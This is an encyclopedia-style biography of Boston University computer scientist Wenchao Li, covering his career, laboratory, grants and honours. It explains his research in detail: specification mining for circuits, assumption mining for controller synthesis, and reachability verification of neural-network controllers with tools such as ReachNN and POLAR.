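# Wenchao Li: career and research from Berkeley specification mining to Boston University

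## Wenchao Li's education, posts, laboratory and honours

Wenchao Li is a computer scientist and an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Boston University, where he directs the Dependable Computing Laboratory. He develops methods for making computing systems safe and reliable. His early work dealt mainly with digital circuits, while his later work deals mostly with robots, vehicles and other machines that use machine learning. Throughout, he has studied how engineers can state exactly what a system should do and make sure that it does it. Li received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013. He then worked for more than two and a half years at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, and joined Boston University in 2016.

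### Specification and verification

An elevator is enough to show what the two questions involve. Li (2013), in *Specification Mining*, his doctoral dissertation, uses the rule that the door should remain closed until the elevator reaches the target floor. Everyone understands the sentence, but a computer cannot check a controller against it while it is in English. For that, engineers need a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Li writes the elevator rule as follows:

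G (elevator moves → (door closed U reaches target floor))

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if ... then", and U means "until". The formula is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), the main variant of temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time. It is either true or false of any complete run of the elevator. It is false if the door opens between floors. It is also false if the elevator sets off and then hangs in the shaft forever with its door shut, because "until" in LTL requires the awaited event to happen. An engineer who wanted only a rule about doors has therefore demanded more than she meant to. Such slips are common. Li cites a report from IBM's laboratory in Haifa that engineers got roughly 30% of their formulas wrong when they first ran formal verification on a new hardware design.

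Formal verification means proving by computation that a model of a system satisfies its specification. For the elevator, an engineer would describe the controller as a set of states, each with a floor, a door position, a motor setting and a list of waiting calls, together with the permitted steps from one state to the next. In a method called model checking, a program then works through the states the model can reach. If some sequence of steps breaks the formula, the program returns that sequence as a counterexample, so the engineer can see what went wrong. If no sequence does, the formula holds for every run of the model, including runs that no tester would have thought to try. The proof applies only to the model and the formula as written. A jammed door sensor that the engineer left out of the model can still cause an accident, and proving the wrong formula is of little help.

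An elevator is also a cyber-physical system, in which software controls physical equipment, as are cars, aircraft and robots. These systems are harder to verify than purely digital circuits because speed and position vary continuously and a correct command can do harm if it arrives late.

### From Berkeley to Boston University

Most of the dates in Li's career come from his curriculum vitae of about March 2020. He lists two bachelor's degrees from Berkeley, a B.S. in electrical engineering and computer sciences and a B.A. in economics, both dated 2003 to 2007. His first two papers appeared in March and April 2007. One was about monitoring the physical activity of people in assisted living at home, and the other was about protecting circuits against temporary faults. The co-authors of the second paper included Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley professor who became Li's adviser for his master's degree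 and doctorate.

Li's master's thesis applied formal methods to reverse engineering, the task of working out what a chip does from only a list of its logic gates. He worked on his doctorate from 2007 to 2013, and Andreas Kuehlmann and Francesco Borrelli sat on his committee with Seshia. His doctoral research was on specification mining, which infers likely specifications from observations of a system's behaviour. In his acknowledgements, Li traces some of the ideas to his summer 2008 internship with Alessandro Forin at Microsoft Research in Redmond. He also thanks Natarajan Shankar and Shalini Ghosh, his mentors during an internship at SRI, and counts Shankar among his role models.

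Li's first job after his doctorate was at SRI, where he started as a postdoctoral fellow in November 2013. In *Specification Mining*, a talk he gave at Microsoft Research in March 2014, he calls his group there Formal Methods and Dependable Systems. SRI promoted him to computer scientist in March 2015. Between that month and April 2016, he gave a talk called "Human-Centric Formal Methods" at nine universities, including Boston University on 29 February 2016. He joined the Boston University faculty as an assistant professor in July 2016.

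Li was promoted to associate professor with tenure in 2024, probably in the spring. Stanton, in *BU ENG Researcher Wenchao Li Receives Prestigious NSF CAREER Award*, correctly called him an assistant professor early that year. His laboratory announced the promotion on 8 May, in Boston University's *Wenchao has been promoted to Associate Professor with Tenure* (2024). Lutchen, the interim provost, confirmed it in *Faculty Tenure and Promotions on the Charles River Campus*, naming Li among 27 faculty members newly promoted to that rank with tenure. Waters, in *Promotions of Lecturers and Faculty with Modified Titles*, later gave 19 April and 27 June as the dates of that year's announcements for associate and full professors, and the earlier date fits the laboratory's post better. The computer science department's profile of him, Boston University's *Wenchao Li* (2017), still has the old title,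 even though someone edited the page in November 2025. He holds affiliate appointments in that department and in systems engineering.

Papers by other researchers named Wenchao Li can easily turn up in a search for his work. The computer science bibliography dblp lists five others, who work in mainland China, Hong Kong and Australia. His own entry is *Wenchao Li 0001*, which lists Boston University as his affiliation and Berkeley and SRI as former ones.

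This kind of record is good evidence for degrees, posts and dates, and the documents mostly agree where they overlap. But Li or his employer wrote most of it. A curriculum vitae shows that a paper exists and where it appeared, but readers need the paper's proofs and experiments to judge whether its method works.

### The Dependable Computing Laboratory

Li's group at Boston University develops machine learning techniques and formal methods, which the university's faculty profile, *Wenchao Li*, calls computational proof methods. Applications range from electronic circuit design to teams of robots and self-driving cars. The emphasis has changed since 2014, when Li described his research simply as improving the dependability of computing systems. By 2020, his curriculum vitae listed "A.I. Safety" second among his interests, after formal methods. Boston University's current *Biography* places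 his work at the intersection of formal methods and machine learning, with a focus on autonomous systems and on neuro-symbolic reasoning, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.

Five students have completed doctorates with him, according to the laboratory's roster, Boston University's *People*.

| Graduate | Period | Dissertation | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiameng Fan | 2017–2022 | *Towards Provable Safe and Robust Learning-Enabled Systems* | Software engineer, Google |
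| Kacper Wardega | 2017–2023 | *Securing Multi-Robot Systems with Inter-Robot Observations and Accusations* | Security machine learning researcher, Stellar Cyber |
| Feisi Fu | 2019–2024 | *Neural Network Editing: Algorithms and Applications* | Machine learning engineer, TikTok |
| Weichao Zhou | 2018–2024 | *Specification-Guided Imitation Learning* | Postdoctoral researcher, MIT; then applied scientist, Amazon |
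| Panagiota Kiourti | 2018–2024 | *Enhancing Deep Learning Security through Explainability and Robustness* | Senior software engineer, Carbon |

All five went into industry, Zhou after a postdoc. Zhou was also Li's master's student from 2016 to 2018, so he spent about eight years in the group. The titles show how far the laboratory has moved from digital circuits. Four of the five concern systems that learn, and Wardega's concerns robots that monitor one another for signs of an attack.

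The group has four current doctoral students. H. M. Sabbir Ahmad, whom Li advises jointly with Christos Cassandras, works on optimal control, the security of cyber-physical systems and safe reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect more reward while staying within set limits. Zijian Guo also studies safe reinforcement learning, together with formal methods. Chenyu Wang, whose other adviser is Kayhan Batmanghelich, works on explaining what AI models do and measuring their uncertainty. The fourth student joined in autumn 2025 to work on machine learning, formal methods and neuro-symbolic AI. The group has also trained master's students and undergraduates, and hosted five high-school students through the university's RISE summer programme.

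Li created two graduate courses. Computer-Aided Verification and Synthesis, which he first taught in autumn 2017, covers formal specifications, verification techniques and synthesis (the automatic construction of a system from its specification). Cyber-Physical Systems followed in autumn 2019 and includes applications in robotics, medical devices, and smart homes and factories. He has also taught existing courses on algorithms, embedded systems and digital design.

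The curriculum vitae lists amounts and roles for the laboratory's funding up to early 2020. In the table, NSF is the US National Science Foundation, and DARPA and AFRL are research agencies of the US military. A principal investigator (PI) leads a grant or one institution's part of it.

| Project | Funder and period | Li's role | Li's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting teams of robots against cyber attacks | NSF, 2019–2022 | Co-PI; Roberto Tron is PI | About half of $835,405 |
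| Extensible cyber-physical systems | NSF, 2016–2020 | Lead PI | $225,000 of $425,000 |
| Adaptive embedded software (DyAdEm) | DARPA/AFRL, 2016–2019 | PI of a subcontract from SRI | About $250,000 of $5.1 million |
| Assistant for writing programs (PASCALI) | DARPA/AFRL, 2016–2018 | PI of a subcontract from SRI | About $200,000 of $6.3 million |
| Safety of learning-enabled vehicles and transport | Toyota InfoTechnology Center, two gifts, 2018 | Sole PI | $100,000 |
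| Networks of trust (SecNet) | Hariri Institute, 2018 | PI, jointly with Tron | $12,327 of $24,655 |

Li's shares come to about $1.2 million. More than a third came through SRI, on two subcontracts that began in July 2016, the month he started at Boston University. His share of each of these two projects was below 5%, so their large totals would overstate the size of his laboratory.

Engineers design many cyber-physical systems without future changes in mind, so a later update can force them to verify everything again. The first of the two NSF projects addressed this problem. Boston University's *A Framework for Extensibility-Driven Design of Cyber-Physical Systems* sets out a method in which designers first identify the constraints, such as timing limits, on which correct behaviour depends. They then choose the design that leaves the most room for later changes within those constraints.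 When an update arrives, they check whether rearranging the software can accommodate it before redoing any verification.

The robot project began in January 2018, when the Hariri Institute, the university's centre for computational research, gave Li seed money for SecNet, according to Boston University's *HIC Data Science Faculty Fellow, Research Awardee Receive Career Development Professorship Awards*. Twenty months later he and Tron, a mechanical engineer, had an NSF grant more than thirty times as large to work on the same problem. The work's premise, as described in Boston University's *Multiagent Physical Cognition and Control Synthesis Against Cyber Attacks*, is that attackers can use connected robots to do physical damage. In February 2024, after the funding list ends, Li won an NSF CAREER award, a five-year grant for early-career faculty, to study imitation learning under formal specifications.

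### Honours

Berkeley gave Li its Leon O. Chua Award in 2013, the year he finished his doctorate. The award recognizes outstanding achievement in nonlinear science, the study of systems whose output is not proportional to their input.

In 2015 the dissertation also won Li the *ACM Outstanding Ph.D. Dissertation Award in Electronic Design Automation (OPDA)*. The award comes from SIGDA, the design automation group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which is the main professional society for computer scientists. Design automation is the use of software to design and check electronic circuits. The award is for the dissertation that contributes most substantially to the theory or application of the field. A committee of experts from universities and industry chooses the winner, who receives a plaque and $1,000. Most years have one winner, but a few have had two and some have had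 none. Of Li's honours before 2024, this one is the best evidence about the quality of his research, because specialists outside his university compared his dissertation with others. It covers only his work up to 2013, not his later research on neural networks.

The Design Automation Conference's official list of that year's prizes, *52nd DAC Awards*, places Li at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where he never held a post. This is probably a copying error, since the prizewinner listed directly above him did work there. The same entry correctly names Seshia of Berkeley as his adviser.

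In 2018, Li received two appointments at Boston University that supported promising early-career faculty. One was the Peter J. Levine Career Development Professorship, which the College of Engineering and Levine, an alumnus, created in 2015 for rising junior faculty in Li's department. The dean selects the holder, who receives a three-year stipend for scholarly and laboratory work. In a congratulatory memo, *2018-2019 Career Development Professorship Awardees*, Morrison (2018), then provost, called Li "a leading researcher in all areas of dependable computing", which is generous praise for someone two years into a first faculty post.

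The other appointment was a three-year Junior Faculty Fellowship at the Hariri Institute. The programme recognises junior faculty in the computational sciences and gives them a base for collaborating across departments. The institute's steering committee chooses fellows from nominations, and Li was one of six in 2018. In the Hariri Institute's *Institute Announces 2018 Junior Faculty Fellows*, his department chair, W. Clem Karl, welcomed the choice because Li connected computing "across multiple domains and applications", and gave self-driving cars as an example of the systems Li hoped to make safe. Li held both appointments until 2021, according to his Boston University College of Engineering profile, *Wenchao Li*.

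## Inferring specifications at Berkeley and SRI

A verification tool can check only the specifications that engineers give it, and engineers write too few good ones. Li's prizewinning dissertation starts from this shortage. Li cites an estimate that checking already accounted for 60–70% of the cost of developing a processor. Some of the formulas that engineers did write tested nothing. For instance, "Every request eventually gets a grant" is true of any model in which no request ever arrives. According to the IBM report on faulty formulas, which Li also cites here, typically 20% of the formulas in the first runs on a new design were true for some such empty reason.

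Li had a program propose formulas from traces of the running system. Earlier tools had mostly done this for software. Digital circuits are harder because hundreds of signals change in parallel, and a trace can span millions or billions of clock cycles.

### Mining rules from circuit traces

Li's tool, SAM (Scalable Assertion Miner), starts from templates, which are formulas with blanks for the events. A simple template is "whenever a happens, b happens at the next step", written G (a → X b), where X means "at the next step". Li illustrates it with this trace: reset, request, reset, request, grant. Six ordered pairs of events could fill the blanks, and three of the resulting rules fail on the trace. For example, "a grant follows every request" fails because a reset comes after the first request. "A request follows every reset" holds both times. The two rules that begin with a grant also hold,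 but only because the trace ends at the grant. SAM has an option to discard such unfinished cases.

SAM tests every pair in one pass by keeping a table with a monitor in each cell. A monitor is a small state machine that enters an error state as soon as the trace breaks its rule. At each step, the program updates only the rows and columns of the events that just occurred. At the end, the rules whose monitors never entered the error state are the candidates.

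This would still take too long on a raw circuit trace, so SAM splits the design into its modules, the blocks engineers build it from, and keeps only the moments when a signal changes value. Li chose templates that need no other information. In one, changes in two signals alternate. In another, a signal keeps its new value until a second signal changes. The loosest requires only that a change in one signal eventually follows a change in the other.

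Each of these rules relates only two events, so SAM combines them into larger rules. If two events always occur in the same cycles, it merges their rules. It also chains rules. If a alternates with b, b with c, and a with c, then the three always occur in the order a, b, c. SAM then ranks the results by how often a pattern occurred or how early it first appeared.

Li, Alessandro Forin and Seshia published the method in 2010, according to the laboratory's *Publications* list. The dissertation reports tests on four designs, all run on a netbook with 1 GB of memory. The router in the table passes data packets between processor cores on a chip. I2C and CAN are standards for connecting chips and control units, respectively.

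| Design | Cycles in trace | Average length after reduction | Rules before merging | Rules after merging | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eMIPS processor | 5 million | 5,408 | 2,079 | 1,028 | 51 s |
| Chip-multiprocessor router | 230,000 | 12,420 | 120 | 74 | 13 s |
| I2C interface | 1.6 million | 20,904 | 389 | 308 | 9 s |
| CAN interface | 26 million | 36,100 | 3,272 | 1,356 | 71 s |

These are fast times for such a weak computer, especially for the processor, which has more than 20,000 signals. But Li made the task easier by recording only storage elements less than five bits wide, which leaves out most of the data moving through a chip. He also slightly overstates the results when he says in his summary that the traces shrank about a thousandfold. That fits the processor, but the router's trace shrank only about nineteenfold. Merging more than halved the number of rules for the processor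 and the CAN interface, but removed only a fifth for the I2C interface.

### Locating faults

Mined rules can help find a fault before anyone has confirmed that they are correct, and even a rule that holds only by accident can show where a run went wrong. SAM mines one trace from a good run and one from a failed run, then looks for rules that hold in one and break in the other. The rule that breaks earliest points to a module and a time.

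Li tested this by injecting 31 faults into the router, which has 14 modules. A stuck-at fault freezes a signal at one value, and a transient fault briefly corrupts one bit.

| Fault | Experiments | Correct module | Within 15 cycles of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at | 5 | 100% | – |
| Wrong state transition | 3 | 100% | – |
| Wrong assignment | 7 | 57% | – |
| Transient | 16 | 56% | 81% |

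SAM named the correct module in about 21 of the 31 experiments, compared with about two expected from random guessing. The conditions were favourable because Li used the same test program and traffic pattern for the good and faulty runs, whereas a failure in the field would also come with many harmless differences. He planted three faults in the processor, and each time SAM ranked the faulty module first among 278. On average it tied with six other modules, but the ranking would still save an engineer a lot of searching.

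In 2012 Li, Zach Wasson and Seshia also applied pattern mining to reverse engineering, the subject of his master's thesis.

### Patterns without templates

A miner that relies on templates finds only the kinds of rule that someone thought to include. Li and Seshia tried to do without them. They treated a trace as a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each signal and a column for each cycle, and cut the grid into short overlapping windows. Their program looks for a set of basic patterns from which it can rebuild every window by laying patterns on top of one another. Written with matrices, the task is to find B and S such that

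D = B ∘ S

Each column of D is an observed window, each column of B is a basic pattern, and S shows which patterns make up each window. The symbol ∘ means matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplying and "or" in place of adding. Each column of S can contain only a limited number of ones, so the program must build each window from few patterns. Li took this idea from sparse coding, a machine-learning technique for describing data with a few components at a time.

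To find a fault, the program scans a failed trace and reports the first window it cannot rebuild. Li tried this first on an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two competing requests to grant. Patterns from a single 100-cycle trace were enough to rebuild every window in 100 new traces. He then flipped one random bit in each new trace, and the program found the right window in 84 of them.

On the router, the program found 55 of 99 flipped bits. In the other 44 traces, the patterns could also rebuild the corrupted window, so the program reported nothing. Checking traces against a list of the windows from the good run would have been worse, because all 99 traces contained an unlisted window even before Li flipped a bit. Sparseness contributed little to the search because Li allowed up to 52 patterns per window. Each window had only 28 cells (14 signals over two cycles), and no window needs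 more patterns than it has ones.

The method also comes with a proof that if the good traces include every starting state and every transition of the correct design, any two-cycle window the program reports is a real departure from correct behaviour. Li concedes that tests of large designs seldom cover every transition.

### When a mined rule is wrong

A mined rule describes what happened, which may not be what should happen. Suppose an arbiter has a bug that makes it ignore its second input. A miner will then report that requests on this input never get a grant, and the traces will support that rule as well as any correct one.

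Traces from a correct design can also mislead. One mined rule was that the router keeps requesting an output channel until its buffer is empty. But the test traffic was light enough for each packet to leave before the next arrived, so heavier traffic might well break the rule. Li accepts that mined specifications are only as good as their traces. He suggests that engineers can also read the rules as a record of what their tests have covered, and use it to decide what to test next.

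An engineer has to confirm each mined rule before anyone uses it for verification. Ranking helps her decide where to begin, but a rule's frequency or early appearance doesn't show that it is right, because a bug that occurs in every run also produces a very frequent pattern. The processor still had 1,028 rules after merging, which would take about 17 hours to review at a minute each. Li does not say how many a designer would accept.

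He also tried to get help from people who know nothing about circuits. CrowdMine, which he built with Seshia and Somesh Jha, is an online game that turns short pieces of a trace into grids of coloured squares. The player marks a pattern that three grids share. In about a week, anonymous players of the first version found 165 patterns in the arbiter's traces. The three most popular were correct rules. The top one, which players found 31 times, was that the arbiter gives no grants when there are no requests. Most of the other patterns were false.

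Li therefore added a model checker to the second version. If the design can break the player's rule, the game shows the counterexample as another grid and the player tries again. This removes rules that held only by accident in the test data, because the model checker covers every run of the design. It cannot reject a rule that records a bug, because that rule is true of the buggy design, so someone who knows what the design is for still has to judge the rules. The game succeeded on an arbiter with four visible signals, but this does not show that it would work for a whole processor.

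### Mining a missing assumption

Li also used mining in synthesis, where a gap in the specification can prevent the synthesis program from building any system. He concentrated on missing assumptions about the environment, which is everything the controller does not control. Engineers often take these assumptions for granted and seldom write them down.

As an illustration, suppose that a controller must obey two rules:

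G (r → X g)

G (c → X ¬g)

A specification is unrealizable if no controller can guarantee it for every input from the environment. For example, suppose a request r requires a grant g at the next step, and a cancel c forbids one. A controller can satisfy both rules as long as r and c never occur together. But if the environment sends r and c at once, the next step would need both a grant and no grant.

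In work with Lili Dworkin and Seshia, published in 2011, Li used failed synthesis attempts to find missing assumptions. When synthesis fails, existing software can compute a counterstrategy, a plan for choosing inputs that makes every possible controller fail. In the illustration, the plan is to send r and c together. Li's tool fills in templates such as "a or b always holds" until it finds a statement that the counterstrategy violates. It adds the statement to the specification as an assumption and tries synthesis again, repeating these steps until the specification becomes realizable or the templates run out. In the illustration, the assumption G ¬(r ∧ c), that r and c never occur together, is enough.

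The assumption that nobody ever cancels would also work, but it would exclude ordinary behaviour. Li wants assumptions that restrict the environment as little as possible, but his program picks at random among simple candidates in each round. He calls the tool a recommendation system and leaves the choice of assumptions to the engineer.

To test the tool, he removed known assumptions from working specifications and checked whether it could restore them. It restored two of the four that he describes. In the other two cases, it found a different assumption that also made the specification realizable. One of these cases concerned a communication bus designed by the chip company ARM. The removed assumption was that a device asking for locked access to the bus must also be requesting the bus. The tool instead generated the assumption that the device must release its lock from time to time, which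 identifies the cause of the problem less precisely.

The dissertation also contains a real counterpart to the request and the cancel, based on an infant incubator that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses as an example in a handbook on writing requirements. One requirement says that the temperature regulator goes from starting mode to normal mode when its status is good, and another says that it goes from starting mode to failed mode when a start-up timer runs out. No requirement covered both happening at once, and the tool proposed the assumption that they never do. Li notes that this may be false of a real incubator, but it shows exactly where the requirements clash. He and his colleagues had written both sentences from a diagram in the handbook, so the clash may have come from their wording.

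### Handing control to a driver

With Dorsa Sadigh, Shankar Sastry and Seshia, Li used mined assumptions to build a warning system for self-driving cars. No controller can guarantee that it will complete certain driving tasks, because other drivers can get in the way. A car could instead drive itself while a suitable assumption about the traffic holds, and call on its driver when the assumption fails. In 2013 the US road safety agency had described this kind of limited self-driving and said that the driver must have a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". Their system must therefore warn the driver at least T steps before any failure, where T is the driver's response time.

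His algorithm treats the counterstrategy as a graph of moves that lead towards failure. It first deletes the states fewer than T steps from failure, where a warning would come too late. It then finds the set of moves with the lowest total weight whose removal cuts every remaining path to failure. A move's weight depends on how likely it is to end in failure and how long the driver would have to stay in control. The mined assumption is that the traffic never makes these moves. Synthesis software builds the automatic controller on that assumption, and a monitor warns the driver as soon as one of the moves occurs.

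In the main example, car A has to keep car B in view on a two-lane road of ten squares, while car C can block its view. No automatic controller can guarantee this. With T set to one step, the algorithm found three opening moves by B and C that should trigger a warning. In one of them, B moves ahead to square 8 while C comes up to square 5, from which it can block A's view of B at the next step. (The dissertation prints the formula for the third move without its "not", evidently by mistake.) As long as none of these moves occurs, car A provably follows B.

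Li proves that the method gives timely warnings in general, as long as the car does not start too close to a failure. The proof also covers the car's behaviour between the warning and the driver's response, but not what the driver does afterwards. The model of the road leaves out the physics of the cars, such as braking distances. The example shows that the algorithm works, but it is not evidence about safety on real roads.

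### English requirements and unsynchronized clocks

All of this assumes that engineers can read and write temporal logic, but most cannot. ARSENAL, an SRI project led by Shalini Ghosh, lets them start from requirements in English. Li co-authored the paper describing the system, *ARSENAL* (Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues, 2014), and the system uses his method of mining assumptions.

The program first joins technical terms such as "Regulator Mode" into single words. A standard parser then works out the grammatical links between the words, and a set of hand-written rules turns these links into logic. From a sentence saying that the heat must be off whenever the regulator is in its starting mode, the program produces a formula of this form:

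G (Regulator_Mode = INIT → Heat_Control = Off)

ARSENAL then checks whether the formulas contradict one another and whether any controller could satisfy them all. If none could, Li's method suggests missing assumptions. The user still has to help with the translation. For instance, a requirement to change the regulator's mode usually concerns the next step, but the English sentence has no word for "next". In the incubator study, the user therefore had to mark which variables were inputs, states and outputs.

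To test how robust the translation was, Ghosh and colleagues altered sentences from two sets of requirements and counted how often ARSENAL still produced the right formula. One set had 36 sentences about TTEthernet, a type of computer network, and the other had 42 about the incubator. When they replaced "and" with "or", ARSENAL got 87% of 16 altered network sentences and 92% of 13 altered incubator sentences right. When they changed "is" to "is not", it got all 17 altered network sentences and 92% of 13 altered incubator sentences right.

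ARSENAL did worst when they rewrote "if A then B" as "B if A", translating only 65% of 40 incubator sentences correctly. The two forms mean the same, and an engineer might use either. At that error rate, someone who can read temporal logic has to check every formula, and ARSENAL was meant to reduce the need for such people.

Li's other main project at SRI dealt with timing. In *Design and verification of multi-rate distributed systems*, Li, Gérard and Shankar (2015) consider systems of computers that each run at regular intervals by their own clock and exchange messages. The clocks drift apart and the messages take time to arrive, so a computer may act on old information. The method assumes the drift and the delay have known limits. If a computer checks for messages every 10 milliseconds and each message takes at most 2 milliseconds to arrive, it reads every message within 12 milliseconds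 of sending, plus a small allowance for drift. Engineers describe such a system in RADL, a language with exact rules for how a system's parts compute and communicate. They have to supply the timing limits themselves, and any proof holds only within those limits.

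## Guarantees for neural-network controllers, with Qi Zhu, Xin Chen and Chao Huang

At Boston University, Li began working on proofs about neural-network controllers, mainly with Qi Zhu, Xin Chen and Chao Huang. Such a controller is a neural network that takes a physical system's state as input and outputs a control action. Engineers train it from examples or by trial and error instead of writing the control rules themselves.

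Li knew Zhu from Berkeley and thanked him in his dissertation. They began publishing together in 2015 and in 2017 surveyed the design automation of cyber-physical systems with Seshia and Shiyan Hu. When the group published its first tool in 2019, Zhu and Huang were at Northwestern University and Chen was at the University of Dayton. By 2023 only Huang had moved, to the University of Liverpool.

Chen brought Flow\*, a program he had built with two colleagues to compute which states a system of differential equations can reach. Huang had already worked on verifying systems with random behaviour. She is first author of two of the group's three main papers on neural-network controllers, and Li's student Jiameng Fan co-wrote all three. Huang, Zhu and Li also verified control systems that sometimes miss their deadlines, a problem close to Li's work on timing at SRI.

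### How errors grow in a loop

A system is safe if its reachable set, which is all the states it can enter from a given set of starting states, contains no dangerous state. No algorithm can compute this set exactly for nonlinear systems in general, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and usually larger. If the over-approximation contains no dangerous state, the system is safe. If it contains one, the result is "unknown", because the true set may not contain it. A useful tool therefore has to keep the over-approximation close to the true set.

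This is difficult when a network and a physical system repeatedly take each other's output as input. Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller outputs u = max(0, x), and the next state is x − 0.5u. The system starts somewhere in [−1, 1]. Positive states are halved and negative states stay the same, so the exact range after one step is [−1, 0.5]. A tool that records only separate ranges for x and u, [−1, 1] and [0, 1], must allow for x = −1 together with u = 1, which never happens, so it computes [−1.5, 1]. The next step starts from this wider range and gives [−2, 1]. After ten steps the tool has reached [−6, 1], although the real system never leaves [−1, 1].

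Boxes cause a similar problem in two or more dimensions. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If that box turns by another 45 degrees, the next box has four times the original square's area, even though the square itself, now turned by 90 degrees, would fit in a box of its own size. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022), which presents a competing method from Johns Hopkins University, attributes the compounding of errors over long runs to this growth, known as the wrapping effect.

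### ReachNN

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, preserved the link between x and u by replacing the network with a polynomial. The polynomial has to match the network only on the small region where the system can be at that moment, and the tool builds a new one at every control step. They chose Bernstein polynomials, which blend samples of a function taken at evenly spaced points. For a network κ with one input between a and b, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

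P(x) = Σ κ(a + k(b − a)/d) · C(d, k) · tᵏ · (1 − t)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, where t = (x − a)/(b − a)

The sum runs over k from 0 to d, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. With several inputs, the samples form a grid.

In the example, degree 2 needs samples at −1, 0 and 1, where u is 0, 0 and 1. Only the last term remains, so P(x) = (x + 1)²/4. This curve never falls below u and exceeds it by at most 1/4, at x = 0. The next state therefore lies in

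x − (x + 1)²/8 + [0, 1/8]

The polynomial part rises from −1 to 0.5 as x goes from −1 to 1, so the enclosure is [−1, 0.625]. This is 0.125 wider than the exact range, compared with 1 wider for the range from separate intervals.

Anyone can read the error of 1/4 off a graph, but a network with dozens of neurons and several inputs needs a general method. ReachNN relies on the network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change:

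|κ(x) − κ(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

The tool finds a value for L by multiplying together a limit for each layer of the network. The theory of Bernstein polynomials then gives an error bound for a network with m inputs:

ε = (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · w

Here d₁ to dₘ are the polynomial's degrees in each input, and w is the longest side of the region. In the example L = 1, d = 2 and w = 2, so ε is about 0.71, nearly three times the true error. The tool gets a tighter bound by cutting the region into small boxes and comparing the network with the polynomial at the centre of each. It adds an allowance for what might happen between the centres:

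ε = L · √((w₁/p₁)² + … + (wₘ/pₘ)²) + the largest gap at any centre

Side j of the region has length wⱼ and is cut into pⱼ pieces, which divides the region into boxes. With 100 pieces, the error bound in the example drops to about 0.265. ReachNN adds this error above and below the polynomial, which would give an enclosure of roughly [−1.13, 0.63]. Greater accuracy takes more computing time. For a network with four inputs, halving the allowance takes sixteen times as many boxes.

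ReachNN passes the polynomial and its error to Flow\*, which works with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that together enclose a function. Flow\* combines the Taylor model for the control action with the physical system's differential equations to compute Taylor models for the state until the next control step. The polynomials keep most of the dependence between state and action, so only the intervals can grow in the way described above.

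Huang and colleagues tried ReachNN on six small systems with two to four state variables, each with four different networks. The networks differed in their activation function, the fixed curve that each neuron applies to its input. ReLU is max(0, x), and the sigmoid and tanh functions are smooth S-shaped curves. In one test, the system had to enter a small target region after 35 steps. ReachNN proved that it would, whereas the bounds from plain intervals had grown too wide to be useful by step 25.

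Huang and colleagues used ReachNN to prove the required property for 16 of the 24 networks, in times ranging from 108 seconds to almost three hours. Two competing tools were much faster on the networks they could verify. Sherlock, which Chen had co-written, accepts only ReLU networks and verified all six of them in 3 to 139 seconds. Verisig accepts only sigmoid and tanh networks and verified six of the twelve in 7 to 35 seconds, including two that ReachNN could not. ReachNN was more general, and verified four of the six networks that mixed ReLU with another function, which neither of the other tools could analyse.

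A large Lipschitz constant can defeat the method. For a network that balanced a pendulum on a cart, the computed constant was 874.5, and the error bound became too large to use at the tenth of 25 steps. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a new network to imitate the old one while keeping its Lipschitz constant low, by minimising

average difference from the old network's output + λL

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The new network controlled the pendulum comparably well with a constant of 14.7, and its reachable sets were much tighter. The group developed the idea in a second 2019 paper on "verification-aware" distillation (distillation means training one network to copy another). Any resulting proof is about the copy, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to install the copy.

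### POLAR and POLAR-Express

A more basic limitation of ReachNN is that the size of its polynomial grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by approximating one neuron at a time, since each activation function has a single input however many variables describe the state. It represents the state as a Taylor model, computes the weighted sums that enter the first layer, replaces each activation function with a polynomial plus an interval, and passes the results to the next layer. The output is a Taylor model of the control action as a function of the system's starting state.

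For each activation function, POLAR tries both a Bernstein polynomial and a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function's value and derivatives at one point. It combines each with the uncertain input and keeps the one with the smaller error. In one example with a sigmoid, the polynomial that was more accurate by itself produced almost twice the error of the other after this step.

POLAR also adapts a technique from work on differential equations to reduce the wrapping effect. When an error box passes through several layers, the program first multiplies the layers' matrices together and draws a new box only at the end. For the turning square, this means a single 90-degree turn, after which the square fits its box exactly.

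The hardest test was a quadrotor drone with twelve state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. For the widest set of starting states, POLAR completed all 50 control steps only with both new techniques, taking 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0 took over five hours on the first three steps, and another tool, NNV, ran out of memory during the first. When the starting set was an eighth as wide, POLAR took 270 seconds. Adding neurons or layers mattered much less than widening the starting set.

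POLAR verified all 28 controllers in the main comparison. Huang and colleagues report that it was on average 8 times as fast as the next-best tool, and up to 71 times as fast. But the 71-fold figure comes from a comparison with ReachNN\*, the group's own successor to ReachNN, which took 1,413 seconds to POLAR's 20. ReachNN\* also ran on a different machine, because it had run out of memory on the first.

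*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) spread the work on each layer over several processor threads and handled ReLU more precisely. ReLU is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, so its Bernstein polynomial never falls below it. The gap is largest at the kink, x = 0. The error is therefore exactly P(0), which is 1/4 in the worked example, and the program can compute it without samples or a Lipschitz constant. On one ReLU benchmark this cut the time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

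They compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on 30 tasks. It was the only one that settled every task, proving the property in 26 cases and disproving it in four. The table shows results for POLAR-Express and three of the other tools on four of the larger tasks. Attitude control means controlling the orientation of a rigid body.

| Task | POLAR-Express | CORA | JuliaReach | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
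| Adaptive cruise control | 2.8 s | 3.7 s | Unknown | 1,980 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 45.5 s | 33.5 s | 37.3 s | Unknown |
| Attitude control | 8.6 s | 1.9 s | 19.9 s | Unknown |
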